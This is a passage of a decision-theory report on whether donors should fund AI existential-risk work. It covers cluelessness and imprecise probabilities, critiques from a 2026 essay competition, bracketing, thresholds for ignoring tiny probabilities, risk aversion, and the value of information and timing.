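If the benevolent human future is worth 0.2 instead of 2, the total is −0.0122. The programme prevents takeovers at either value, but at 0.2 it mostly replaces them with something worse. DiGiovanni says such a programme lacks outcome robustness, meaning we can't be sure it is aiming at the right outcome.

The programme may also fail to move the outcome as intended, which he calls a lack of implementation robustness. In his second pair of cases, a takeover is worth 0 and a benevolent human future is worth 0.6. The programme's value is +0.0005 if it lowers the probability of a takeover by half a point, and −0.0045 if it raises it by half a point, perhaps by making AI companies complacent. In both cases of the last pair, the programme lowers that probability by 0.2 points. Its value is +0.0010 if benevolent human futures gain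 all 0.2 points, and −0.0003 if most of the gain goes to other outcomes, such as a catastrophic war.

The first kind of robustness is less of a problem for the example programme if the donor counts only living people, since few of them would be better off if humanity went extinct. But the donor still has to judge whether the programme reduces the risk, and the range from −2% to 10% reflects doubt about this.

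DiGiovanni says he made the numbers up, because his point is that nobody can justify narrower ranges. So the calculation can't persuade someone who thinks the evidence justifies narrower ones. With ranges this wide, some combinations were bound to come out negative. For simplicity, DiGiovanni also lets the values of the four outcomes vary independently. If whatever makes an AI future good would usually make a human future good too, fewer combinations are plausible, and the case in which a takeover is worth 0.7 and a benevolent human future only 0.2 may be ruled out.

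### Replies to the argument

DiGiovanni answers most of the published objections in his 2026 summary. Will MacAskill and Nate Soares have both argued that since we don't know which way unknown effects point, we should expect the good and the bad to cancel out. DiGiovanni replies that not knowing the direction is different from having exactly equal reasons on both sides. If we discover a new harm, we should probably expect more undiscovered harms than before, so the balance no longer holds. That is a good reason not to assume a balance after such discoveries, and people have already made many of them. But someone who thinks the next discovery is as likely to be encouraging as discouraging can consistently start from a balance and revise it later. The dispute is then about whether any starting point is better than the others.

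Another objection is that if our judgments about total consequences are even slightly reliable, we can always say which act looks better. Forecasters who answer political questions with a single number do better than random guessing, even on questions they know little about. DiGiovanni answers that nobody has directly tested judgments about total consequences. Success with near-term forecasts is weak evidence that such judgments are reliable, biases in what occurs to people are evidence against it, and he sees no clear way to weigh the two. His answer is weaker for narrower judgments, such as whether governments will adopt a safeguard within ten years, because forecasters already answer similar questions. But slight reliability may not be enough to justify funding the example programme. If the programme has a 20% chance of making any difference, it needs odds of about 56 to 44 to beat the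 alternative.

Gregory Lewis would keep single probabilities but also record how easily new evidence or further thought would change them. Suppose two donors both put the programme's net chance at 4%. One has studied it for years and expects to stay near 4%, while the other made a quick guess and could end up anywhere from −2% to 10%. Both should value the programme at 3,200 lives today, but the second has much more to gain from investigating before giving. Lewis thinks this captures the trouble with complex cluelessness without leaving the donor unable to choose. He adds that a donor who uses a set of probabilities may learn too slowly. If the set includes assignments that hardly respond to evidence, even a series of strong studies won't make all of them favour the same choice.

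DiGiovanni replies that arguments that single probabilities lead to better decisions are usually circular, because they judge the decisions by expected value under a single probability. *Should you go with your best guess?* adds that the arguments for always having definite beliefs are weak and that indefinite ones are a workable alternative. This defends imprecision as an option, but it doesn't show that a donor who settles on 4% is irrational. Lewis's approach also has the practical advantage of showing the donor which guesses to investigate.

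Greaves and MacAskill accept that probabilities may be imprecise but deny that any reasonable range is wide enough to matter. They don't think a reasonable set of probability assignments would include any on which work on AI risk saves as few as 0.001 lives per $100, or one life per $100,000. DiGiovanni thinks this greatly understates how easily such work can backfire. The disagreement is about where the range lies as well as how wide it is. A range from 3% to 100% is far wider than one from −2% to 10%, yet the example programme beats the alternative throughout the wider range. A critic therefore has to show that zero or negative values are reasonable, not just that the estimates differ enormously.

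Other critics object that incomparability permits bad sequences of choices. Mogensen discusses a case from the philosopher Adam Elga in which one bet pays $15 if an event doesn't happen and loses $10 if it does, and a second bet pays $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a $5 profit. If the admissible probabilities of the event include both 30% and 70%, each bet has a negative expected value under one of them, so the unanimity rule permits declining both.

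A donor could also lose money by switching back and forth. Suppose the programme and the alternative are incomparable, and the donor moves $10 million from the programme to the alternative, then pays $100,000 to move it back. The rule permits both switches, but together they cost the donor $100,000 and change nothing else.

Mogensen responds that a series of choices can be irrational even if each choice in it is permissible. DiGiovanni says the objection also relies on a doubtful principle, that people should make each choice without regard to earlier ones. A donor who remembers the first switch can refuse the second. In any case, a rule can prevent bad sequences without showing which option does more good. Comparing only the worst expected values would settle Elga's case and would favour the alternative over the example programme, by 2,000 lives to −1,600. But Mogensen thinks it too pessimistic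 to require people to act as if the worst estimate were correct.

Some people think an argument with such an odd conclusion must contain a mistake. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* compares cluelessness to radical scepticism about the external world, which few people accept even if they can't refute it. DiGiovanni answers that we can't simply see that one act has better total consequences, the way we might see a table. We have to weigh the consequences, and there are too many for us to trust our intuition about the result. He also denies that the argument would stop people from making everyday decisions, such as whether to eat a sandwich. We understand how eating a sandwich affects us and have done it safely many times, but we have no comparable record of improving the distant future.

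### The 2026 essay competition

In June 2026, the Effective Altruism Forum invited essays criticising DiGiovanni's argument and offered up to $50,000 for an original solution or a critique decisive enough to move the debate (Tremlett and Aldred, 2026, *Announcing*). The forum received 76 essays. In August, the judges awarded three smaller prizes but not the large one, and their minds had "not been significantly changed" (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026, *Results*).

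Elliott Thornley showed that comparisons can change when more than two options are available. Suppose one programme saves 8,000 lives if some claim is true and none if it is false, while another does the opposite. The admissible probabilities of the claim run from 10% to 90%, so each programme saves between 800 and 7,200 lives in expectation. Neither is comparable with an alternative that saves 2,000. But flipping a coin to choose between the programmes saves 4,000 lives in expectation whichever admissible probability is used, so it is better than the alternative. A donor can therefore have an impartial reason to prefer one action to another, even with imprecise probabilities.

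Thornley concludes that people should avoid any option that isn't best under at least one admissible probability, and may choose any that is uniquely best under at least one. Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, liked the argument but thought that being best under one probability is weak support for an option that may be terrible under another. He also doubted that people can identify in practice which options are best under some probability, and found it odd to prefer a coin flip to another option when neither result of the flip would be better than that option.

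If each programme works equally well per dollar at half the size, a donor can avoid the coin by splitting the money between them. This helps donors who can find two programmes that would succeed in opposite circumstances, but Mogensen had already doubted, in a related case, that suitable options are easy to find. If the only options are the example programme, the alternative and doing nothing, Thornley's rule excludes doing nothing but permits either of the others.

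One of two joint second prizes of $1,500 went to Magnus Vinding for *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*. Vinding objects that a single dissenting probability shouldn't turn a clear preference into none, and suggests that preferences come in degrees. One of the proposed measures takes the difference between the midpoints of two options and divides it by the sum of half their widths. For the example programme and the alternative, this is

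(3,200 − 2,000) ÷ (4,800 + 0) = 0.25.

A value of 1 would mean that the ranges did not overlap, so 0.25 is a mild preference for the programme. Clifton's main concern was that the ends of real ranges are too vague for such a calculation. If the lowest admissible net chance were −6%, the result would be about −0.06, a very slight preference for the alternative. A commenter on the essay doubted that a set of probabilities contains any useful information beyond what all its members agree on.

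The judges' reaction is only weak evidence that the critics are wrong. One judge was DiGiovanni himself, and another, Clifton, had worked with him on related research. The third, Mogensen, was more independent but had published a similar argument.

### Setting aside what nobody can judge

The other second prize went to a defence of bracketing, which means basing a decision only on the effects we can judge. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) developed two versions. In the bottom-up version, we ask which option is better for each person, set aside everyone for whom we can't tell, and add up the effects on the rest. In the top-down version, we look for the largest groups of people for whom we can tell which option is better overall.

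Bottom-up and top-down bracketing can favor different options. Suppose one option gives 100 days of good health to Ben if a claim is true, or to Cara if it is false. The other gives Ben and Cara 40 days each and Anna 10. If the claim's probability could be anywhere from 10% to 90%, we can't say which option is better for Ben or for Cara. Bottom-up bracketing therefore leaves them both out and favors the second option, which is better for Anna. Top-down bracketing evaluates all three people together and favors the first option, because it gives 100 days in total whether or not the claim is true, while the second gives 90.

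The prize-winning essay *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) defends the bottom-up version on the ground that our reasons to help come from individual people. Anna would have a complaint if we chose the first option, and nobody else clearly would. Mogensen objected that the answer may depend on how we identify people. If we give a name to whoever would get the 100 days under the first option, the second option is certain to be worse for that "person", who then has a clear complaint against it.

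Both versions can also produce circular rankings, in which A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A. Kollin and colleagues consider this the main objection to bracketing, but argue that a natural way of applying it to a series of choices prevents people from exploiting these rankings.

They also argue that bracketing favours near-term causes. Bed nets clearly help children who would otherwise die of malaria, and bracketing lets us set aside people in the distant future, because we can't tell whether bed nets help or harm them. With a net chance between −2% and 10%, we can't tell whether the example programme helps anyone, so bracketing favours bed nets over the programme.

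The result depends on whether we know the direction of the effect, not on how soon it comes. If the programme's net chance for living people were between 3% and 10%, bracketing would favour the programme, since it would save at least 2,400 living people in expectation, while the nets would save only 2,000. A commenter on *Bracketing cluelessness*, a forum post introducing the paper, made a similar point about AI. Many people who worry about the distant future also think AI could soon kill the people who receive nets, so a donor can't set that danger aside as a distant effect.

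DiGiovanni, who helped write the paper, now doubts that the best-justified versions will guide many decisions. Nets are good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and we still don't know how to weigh the benefits against the harms.

### Why cluelessness is no reason to leave

DiGiovanni's argument doesn't imply that donors should stop funding work on existential risk, because it applies to every pair of actions, including continuing and stopping. With a net chance between −2% and 10%, neither funding the example programme nor doing nothing is better than the other. A campaign against the programme is no easier to justify than the programme, because persuading another donor to withdraw the $10 million and keep it would save between −8,000 and 1,600 lives in expectation.

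Moving the money to malaria nets doesn't avoid the problem, because their total value may not be clearly positive or negative either once every unforeseen effect is counted. Only a principle such as bracketing would justify leaving those effects out, and it would have to apply to both options.

Nets would not be better than the programme under the unanimity rule even if they were certain to do more good than harm. Nets save 2,000 lives, so they are better than doing nothing, and the programme is not. But under some admissible probabilities the programme saves more lives than nets, up to 8,000. DiGiovanni points out that one option can be better than doing nothing, and another not, without the first being better than the second.

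He also limits his conclusion to impartial concern for total consequences. Someone who is clueless about those consequences can still be guided by honesty, compassion and other values. A donor may therefore have good reasons to keep a promise to the programme's staff, or to help people they can see suffering, without knowing which choice is better for the world as a whole.

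## Whether a very small chance of success may be ignored

A donor who does settle on a probability of success may find it too small to take seriously. One rule is to pick a threshold and treat any probability below it as zero, however much is at stake. A programme whose chance of success falls below the threshold then has no value, whereas so far in this report a low chance has only reduced that value.

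The rule of ignoring very small chances began as an answer to a puzzle about gambling. In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if heads comes on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and doubles with each further toss. Each possible prize adds $1 to the expected value (half of $2, a quarter of $4), and there is no limit to the number of tosses, so the expected value is infinite. Yet few people would pay much to play. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) quotes a 1714 letter in which Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested that very small probabilities be "neglected and assumed to be zero".

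According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, the naturalist Buffon argued in 1777 that people may disregard any probability of about 1 in 10,000 or less. His reason was that mortality tables gave a healthy man of 56 about that chance of dying within a day, and such a man ignores it. Under this rule, only the first 13 prizes in the St. Petersburg game count, so the game is worth $13.

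In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton (2019) argues that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, however large the prize. Monton's reason is that people who always maximise expected value will, in some situations, needlessly and almost certainly end up poor and close to death.

### Pascal's mugging

The modern version of the puzzle is Pascal's mugging, which Eliezer Yudkowsky described in 2007 and Nick Bostrom in 2009. Suppose an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to save 10^20 lives by magic in return. If you think the chance that this will happen is 1 in 10^15, handing over the wallet saves 100,000 lives in expectation. If you lower the probability, the stranger can promise to save more lives. Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* notes that the case does not depend on an infinite reward, unlike Pascal's wager on the existence of God.

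Philosophers call the willingness to accept such offers fanaticism. In *Expected Value Fanaticism*, Kosonen defines it as the view that any certain benefit is worse than a tiny chance of some sufficiently larger one. A fanatical donor would let one person die for a 1 in 10^26 chance of saving 10^27 others, because that chance saves ten lives in expectation.

One can also refuse the stranger without using a threshold. Karnofsky's formula for extravagant claims does this by making the probability fall faster than the promised reward grows. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (2025) argues that refusing might bring many other unlikely rewards that nobody has mentioned, and that these can offset the one on offer.

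Work on existential risk need not resemble the mugging. The forum entry *Pascal's mugging* criticises applying the term to anything with high stakes, even when the probability isn't tiny. If the example programme has a 10% chance of working, its chance of preventing extinction is 1 in a million. Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill point out that cycling 35 miles carries about the same risk of death, and nobody calls it fanatical to wear a helmet. But a helmet costs much less than $10 million, so the comparison shows only that such probabilities can matter.

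### What the threshold is applied to

Proposed thresholds for ignoring a small probability vary widely. Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, reports that Condorcet proposed about 1 in 100,000, Borel 1 in a million and Monton 5 × 10^-16. The table applies three of them to the example programme, assuming it has a 10% chance of working. A probability equal to the threshold counts as ignored.

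| Probability in question | Size | Buffon | Borel | Monton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction happens this century (Ord's estimate of existential risk) | 1 in 6 | counts | counts | counts |
| The programme works | 1 in 10 | counts | counts | counts |
| 10,000 such programmes together prevent extinction | 1 in 100 | counts | counts | counts |
| The programme prevents extinction | 1 in a million | ignored | ignored | counts |
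| A $1,000 gift to it prevents extinction | 1 in 10 billion | ignored | ignored | counts |

The 10,000 programmes would cost $100 billion, and the table assumes that their effects add up.

People usually apply the rule to the probabilities of outcomes, and in that form it doesn't change the programme's expected value of 8,000 lives. The two outcomes are extinction and survival. The programme lowers the chance of extinction from 16.6667% to 16.6666%, so both outcomes remain far more likely than any threshold. The expected value falls to zero only if the donor applies the threshold to the chance that this $10 million prevents extinction.

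Even then, Monton's threshold would exclude very little. It would rule out gifts of half a cent or less to the example programme, or gifts of up to $25,000 on Tarsney's deliberately low estimate of what money can achieve. It would also rule out Tarsney's long-term grant of $1 million if the grant's value depended on a one in a million scenario about the far future, since the chance of success would then be about 2 × 10^-20.

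### Where to draw the line, and around what

Buffon infers what everyone ought to do from what 56-year-old men do, but their habits may not be rational. His threshold is also 200 billion times as high as Monton's. Wherever the threshold is set, tiny differences in probability near it matter far too much. If it were 1 in a million, a chance just below it of saving 8 billion people would be no better than a chance just above it of saving one person.

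The philosopher Nicholas Smith lets the threshold for ignoring a probability vary from one decision to another, so he doesn't need a single figure for all of them. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his principle permits people to ignore small probabilities but doesn't require them to. A donor who followed it could rationally either fund the example programme or dismiss it.

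The rule's result also depends on how finely one divides the possibilities. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 8 × 10^67, yet one of those orders is certain to come up. *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* makes the same point about extinction by dividing the future into hours. If this century's risk is 1 in 6, the risk in an average hour is about 1 in 5 million. Someone who applied Borel's threshold to each hour separately would ignore the whole risk.

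One repair, which Beckstead and Thomas call tail discounting, is to rank the outcomes from worst to best and ignore only the extremes at each end, up to a fixed total probability. This handles the examples of the cards and the hours. It probably wouldn't discard extinction, even if extinction were unlikely, because there may be a large enough chance of something worse, such as a future full of suffering, to keep extinction out of the tail. But the sudden jump at the threshold remains. Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that any precise repair of this kind either brings back fanatical verdicts or produces circular preferences.

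For a charitable donor, the most damaging objection to ignoring small chances is that they add up. If $5,000 spent on malaria nets saves a life, a gift of 50 cents has a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving one, which Buffon would ignore. Ten thousand people could each correctly apply his rule, keep their 50 cents, and let someone die whom they could have saved together. If driving 500 miles carries a 1 in a million risk of death, driving one mile carries a risk of 1 in 500 million. A driver who ignored risks that small would never wear a seat belt on short trips, however many they made.

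Defenders reply that people should assess similar choices together. That justifies wearing a seat belt, because one driver makes all the trips. It is less clear why a donor should count gifts that other people will make anyway. Kosonen (2023), in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, argues that ignoring small probabilities doesn't undermine the case for focusing on the far future. In one example, an asteroid is heading for Earth and people can launch many defences, each cheap and very unlikely to work. If everyone ignored the small chance that their own defence would work, nobody would launch one, although launching them all would almost certainly succeed.

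If each contribution is assessed separately, whether its chance of success may be ignored depends on how the funding is divided among donors. A foundation able to fund all 10,000 programmes would have a 1 in 100 chance of preventing extinction. If 10,000 donors funded one each, each could call their own contribution worthless, though the programmes and their combined effect would be the same. This is a good reason to apply any threshold to the joint effort, and at that level none of the proposed thresholds comes close to excluding the cause. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that $1 billion of well-targeted spending has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe. That chance is below Buffon's threshold, but spending $100 billion with the same effect per dollar would raise it above the threshold.

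### The price of having no threshold

Rejecting the threshold also causes problems. Beckstead and Thomas imagine someone with one year left to live. The devil offers ten years instead, with a probability of 99.9%, then a hundred years with a probability 99.9% as high, and so on. Each trade multiplies the possible years by ten and adds only a tiny risk, so each looks like an improvement. After 50,000 trades, the person has less than a 1 in 10^21 chance of living 10^50,000 years, and dies that night.

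Beckstead and Thomas find problems with all three possible responses. One can prefer the last ticket to the first, which is fanaticism. One can hold that at some point no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a slightly lower chance of winning it, which they call timidity. Or one can deny that the last ticket is better than the first if each ticket is better than the one before.

Kosonen gives a simplified version of Hayden Wilkinson's argument for fanaticism. Suppose a safe option creates one happy life for certain, and a risky one has a 19% chance of creating ten. A distant planet that the choice can't affect has no happy lives in exactly the cases where the risky option would pay off. Otherwise it has between one and nine, each number having an overall probability of 9%. Adding the lives each option creates to those on the planet gives these totals.

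| Total happy lives | Chance with the safe option | Chance with the risky option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 9% |
| Each number from 2 to 9 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 9% | 19% |

The risky option turns a 10% chance of one life into a 10% chance of ten and changes nothing else, so it clearly makes the total better. If events on the distant planet have no bearing on what to do here, the risky option must also be better when those events are left out. The same construction works with a 1 in a million chance, provided that the prize is more than a million lives and the uncertainty about the planet is spread widely enough. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say that ignorance about a place nobody can affect changes which option is better here.

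Fanaticism conflicts with other principles that seem equally plausible. A fanatic values a St Petersburg game paid in happy lives above every prize it could yield, so whatever prize they win, they will want to exchange it for a new game. Kosonen shows how to exploit this preference. Someone who foresees paying $100 for such an exchange will pay $50 now to prevent it, and so pays to keep a prize they could have kept for free. Beckstead and Thomas add that fanatics who admit any chance of an infinite reward must prefer that chance to any finite reward. Kosonen judges the debate inconclusive, partly because it is unclear how much we can infer about finite cases from these infinite ones.

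A donor considering the example programme doesn't have to settle this question, because someone can reject the stranger's offer and the devil's last ticket while still acting on a chance of 1 in a million.

### Adding zeroes

In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews criticised the argument that, because 10^52 future lives are at stake, even the slightest reduction in existential risk is worth more than anything else. He wrote that giving $1,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute might lower the chance that AI kills everyone by 10^-17, which would save 10^35 lives in expectation, or by only 10^-66, which would save about 10^-14 of a life. Matthews doubted that anyone understands the risk well enough to tell which estimate is closer to the truth.

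The blogger Scott Alexander replied that we can tell, because almost nothing anyone considers has a probability as low as 10^-66. He imagined a researcher about to switch on a dangerous AI. In that second, a tornado carries the researcher off, a meteorite strikes, and terrorists blow up the building where the researcher lands. A presidential election between Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders also ends in a tie, and the researcher has just won the lottery for the second time in a row. Multiplying rough probabilities for these events gives about 10^-65. Anyone who puts a charity's chance of success at 10^-66 is therefore saying that success is about ten times less likely than all of these events happening together.

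Alexander argues that even a made-up number has to be plausible when compared with things whose frequency we know. Inventing a tiny probability is no safer than inventing a large population, even though it feels more cautious. Multiplying thirty-three invented conditions at 1% each is enough to reach 10^-66, and an error in the exponent of the probability distorts the expected value as much as the same error in the exponent of the population.

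The reply applies only to the chance that a plan works, whereas Matthews wrote about the change in risk, which is the chance of helping minus the chance of harming. That difference can be arbitrarily small, or negative, even when neither chance is tiny. The reply also does not show that 10^-17 is right, although that figure is close to Tarsney's low estimate of 2 × 10^-17 for $1,000.

Thorstad criticises the opposite mistake, which is to give unlikely claims too high a probability. He says defenders of existential risk work often give a bold claim about the future a 1% chance without much argument, and then note that 1% of an astronomical value is still astronomical. But countless bold claims are possible, and since most of them exclude one another, most must have very low probabilities. His example is a future in which everyone is tied up and made to listen to Christmas carols for ever,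 to which he would give a probability of less than 1 in 10^100. He adds that when an argument depends on several such claims, their joint probability falls quickly. Eight independent claims at 1% each have a joint probability of 10^-16, which is below even Monton's threshold.

Richard Yetter-Chappell, whom Thorstad was criticising, replied that his 1% was only an illustration, and that the carols are far less credible than the idea that today's dangers will pass. Both have a point. Being conceivable isn't enough to justify giving a claim a 1% probability, but comparing it with an absurd claim doesn't show that its probability should be much lower.

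### Aversion to risk

Some donors take small probabilities into account but are risk averse, meaning they prefer a safer option to a riskier one with the same expected value. How this affects existential risk work depends on what they are averse to.

The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, for example, gives a chance p of a better outcome a weight other than p, and one weight she discusses is p². In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a 1 in 8 chance of winning $8 counts as 1/64 of $8. Applying p² to the example programme in three ways gives very different results.

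1. A donor who fears the worst outcomes for the world applies the weight to humanity's chance of survival. If that chance is 5 in 6, raising it by 1 in a million raises its square by 1.67 in a million. The programme is worth about 13,300 lives, up from 8,000.
2. A donor who wants to be sure of reducing the risk applies it to the 10% chance that the programme works. The weight is 1%, and 1% of 80,000 is 800 lives.
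3. A donor who wants to be sure of actually saving people applies it to the 1 in a million chance of preventing extinction. The weight is 10^-12, and the programme is worth 0.008 lives.

The alternative almost certainly saves 2,000 people, so its value hardly changes across the three cases. The programme is worth much more than the alternative in the first case and less in the other two. People who fear the worst outcomes have a reason to choose the programme, since it makes extinction, the worst outcome, less likely. But those who fear making no difference have a reason to reject it, because it will almost certainly make none.

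Rethink Priorities tested such attitudes by comparing malaria nets and animal welfare campaigns with the hypothetical projects in its 2023 model. It counted only people living in the next 120 to 180 years. The table shows three projects that would remove the same amount of risk if they succeeded (1 to 10 basis points per $1 billion) but have different chances of success. The figures are healthy years of life gained per $1,000, after weighting for risk, and are approximate because they are converted from rounded logarithms.

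| Use of the money | No aversion | Averse to making no difference, version 1 | Averse to making no difference, version 2 | Averse to not reducing the risk | Averse to the worst outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project with an 11% chance of helping and 9% of harming | 50 | −16 | −13 | −25 | 5 |
| Project with a 50% chance of helping and 40% of harming | 200 | −60 | −40 | 40 | 25 |
| Project with an 81% chance of helping and 9% of harming | 400 | about 0 | 60 | 250 | 50 |
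| Malaria nets | 20 | 20 | 16 | 16 | 20 |
| Cage-free campaigns, hens given little weight | 80 | 50 | 50 | 40 | 80 |
| Cage-free campaigns, hens given more weight | 1,300 | 800 | 600 | 600 | 1,300 |

Without risk aversion, all three projects do better than bed nets. A mild aversion to making no difference is enough to make the first two worse than doing nothing, because under these theories failure counts against a project, and harm counts against it even more. A donor who values lowering the risk itself, whether or not a catastrophe would have happened, can still favour the second and third projects, even at the stronger of the two levels of aversion that Duffy tested. The first remains worse than doing nothing. Reliability therefore matters far more to a risk-averse donor than how large a success would be.

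The last column is harder to interpret. Duffy writes that aversion to the worst outcomes makes existential risk work more cost-effective relative to other causes, as the calculation with Buchak's weight would suggest, but in the published results the most reliable project's advantage over nets shrinks from about 20 to 1 to 2.5 to 1. All three projects keep a positive value in this column, whereas two of them lose it under either version of the aversion to making no difference. The sizes of these effects aren't directly comparable, because the columns use mild aversion to making no difference and moderate aversion to the worst outcomes. Adding a strong dislike of raising the risk makes the least certain project's value negative again.

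Cage-free campaigns do well in every column, and they beat all three projects in every column if hens count for as much as Rethink Priorities estimates. The most reliable project beats nets in every column but one. Existential risk work can therefore still be better than nets under some risk aversion, even without counting the far future, but only for projects much more likely to help than anyone has shown real ones to be.

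Aversion to making no difference also runs into the problem of many small steps. Exactly one of the forty programmes works, and that one is worth 80,000 lives. If Buchak's weight is applied to each programme's 1 in 40 chance of being the right one, each programme counts as 50 lives, far fewer than the alternative's 2,000. But a donor who funds all forty is certain to include the right one, so together they are worth the full 80,000 lives, as many as the alternative would save for the same $400 million. Forty cautious donors acting separately would therefore each reject a programme, even though they had no reason to do so as a group.

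## Deciding whether to continue, investigate, wait or leave

A donor could fund all forty programmes, fund none of them, or pay to find out which one works. A cause can be worth funding even when every intervention in it looks worthless, because donors can learn before they choose.

### Two worthless approaches

Suppose a donor is considering two approaches to the same danger, each costing $10 million. One would save an expected 80,000 lives and the other would cause an expected 80,000 deaths, but nobody can tell which is which. Each has an even chance of being the good one, so each has an expected value of zero. Funding both is no better, because the harm from one cancels the benefit from the other.

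A $2 million study could pick the right approach 60% of the time. If the donor funds whichever approach the study favours, the expected result is

(60% × 80,000) − (40% × 80,000) = 16,000 lives.

The study and the approach together cost $12 million, or $750 a life. The table shows the result for studies of different accuracy.

| How often the study is right | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
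|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | none saved |
| 51.5% | 2,400 | $5,000 |
| 60% | 16,000 | $750 |
| 75% | 40,000 | $300 |
| 100% | 80,000 | $150 |

A study that is right half the time is worth nothing, because it is no better than a coin toss. Accuracy of 51.5% is enough for the pair to match the $5,000 alternative. A donor who assessed the approaches one at a time would miss this and reject both.

The required accuracy is low, but the researchers who compared AI safety proposals at first agreed with each other barely more often than they would have by chance. The donor therefore needs some reason to think the study would do better. If its accuracy could be anywhere from 45% to 60%, the result ranges from 8,000 lives lost to 16,000 saved, and buying the study is incomparable with doing nothing.

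### When information is worth its price

Information has value only if it can change the donor's choice and arrives before they have to make it. Its value is the expected result of choosing with it minus the expected result of choosing without it. The next table applies this to the example programme. The donor has $10 million and funds either the programme or the alternative, which saves 2,000 lives.

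| Present chance of working | What a study could find | Lives saved without the study | Lives saved with it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% or 15%, equally likely | 8,000 | 8,000 | 0 |
| 4% | 0% or 8%, equally likely | 3,200 | 4,200 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 0% nine times in ten, otherwise 10% | 2,000 | 2,600 | 600 |

In the first row, the donor would fund the programme whatever the study found, so the study is worth nothing, even though it would make the estimate more accurate. In the second row, the donor would switch to the alternative after a bad result, so the study saves 1,000 more lives. Saving that many lives with the alternative would cost $5 million, so the study is worth buying for any price below that.

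The third row matters most to someone thinking of leaving. The programme is worse than the alternative on present evidence, but a study of it is still worth up to $3 million because it has a one in ten chance of revealing a much better use of the money.

Delay reduces these gains in proportion to the chance that the answer comes too late. If the study of the two approaches took three years and had a 50% chance of finishing in time, the pair would save 8,000 lives in expectation, at $1,500 each. With a 15% chance, the pair would still match the alternative.

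Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, calculated how much a funder of AI risk work would gain from learning how soon advanced AI will arrive. In Cook's model, a funder who was nearly certain of a medium wait, then became convinced of a short one and changed the spending plan to match, would do 40% more good. Changing from a short wait to a medium one would add 20%. Most forecasts change people's views much less than this, so they should be worth less.

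### Early work and late work

A donor who isn't ready to choose can also wait and learn from events instead of paying for a study. Ord (2014) set out the advantages and disadvantages of waiting in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*.

The reason to wait is what Ord calls nearsightedness. The further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. Someone who spends a decade on one part of AI safety may later find that another part mattered more, that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway, or that better tools have made it easy. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

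Other kinds of work are worth more if they happen early.

- Setting direction: if a field is heading the wrong way, correcting it sooner wastes less effort.
- Building skills: a researcher who trains early has more years in which to use the training, and an organisation gains in the same way from becoming more efficient.
- Growing the field: new recruits bring in others. Ord thought an early hour of this work could produce a hundred hours later, though growing too fast could change a movement's values or make it collapse.
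- Starting long sequences: some research has stages that researchers can't do at the same time. Ord was least sure of this reason, since the business examples he knew of needed a lead of only a couple of years.

Ord therefore advised people to set direction and build general resources first, and leave most specialist research until later. He estimated that early work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much as the same work done later.

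A donor should ask how much waiting would improve the choice, rather than simply applying the tenfold penalty for early research to the example programme's 10% chance of working, which already reflects most of the same doubts. If waiting ten years would reveal a programme with a 30% chance of working, waiting is better unless there is more than a two in three chance that the money would then come too late.

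A commenter on Ord's post argued that some specialist research has to come early, because it attracts people who want to do research rather than talk about it, and because people learn things from doing it that they can't learn from planning. Ord had made similar exceptions. In January 2026, the forum's staff revived the post and asked whether the field should have invested more in growth over the previous decade. Few people explained their answers, but most of those who did thought it should have. This is weak evidence, since most of them were already part of the movement.

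Committing early need not sacrifice much, even if nobody yet knows which methods will work. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI company that divides its computing power between making AI more capable, making it safer, and serving customers. Gan tested simple rules for dividing it and found that the company loses little by fixing the share for safety before anyone knows what the safety technology will be, unless safety work also advances capabilities. In the baseline case, taking computing power from customers early on lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is smaller. These figures depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research produces results, which is what a doubtful donor wants to know.

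### If powerful AI may arrive soon

When Ord was writing, a survey of experts gave a median date of 2040 for AI at roughly human level, which left decades to train people and build organisations. Many forecasts now leave much less time. In *Broad Timelines*, written for Forethought, Ord gives 2038 as his own median date for AI that transforms the world, with a 10% chance that it comes within three years and a 10% chance that it takes more than a century.

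If the danger is near, both sides of his earlier argument are weaker. New recruits have less time to become useful, but people can also see the danger more clearly, so specialist research is less likely to focus on the wrong problem, though it still can. LintzA (2025), in *The Game Board has been Flipped*, argued that a few months of events, including a change of US president and a new way of improving AI models, had made many plans for governing AI obsolete.

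Ord warns against waiting for the uncertainty to resolve, because it probably won't until the events are under way. He also thinks people too readily dismiss slow projects. A book takes about five years to have much influence, and he thinks there is a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives within that time. The book therefore keeps 80% of its expected value, and writing it may still be the best thing its author could do. Someone who thinks the chance is 70% should count only 30% of the book's value, a loss that few projects could make up for.

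A slow project can still have value if AI arrives before it is finished. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* discusses starting long research projects now so that AI agents can continue them in a couple of years. One commenter points out that this implies different priorities from planning for humans to finish the work. Researchers would presumably put more effort into stating problems clearly and less into training successors.

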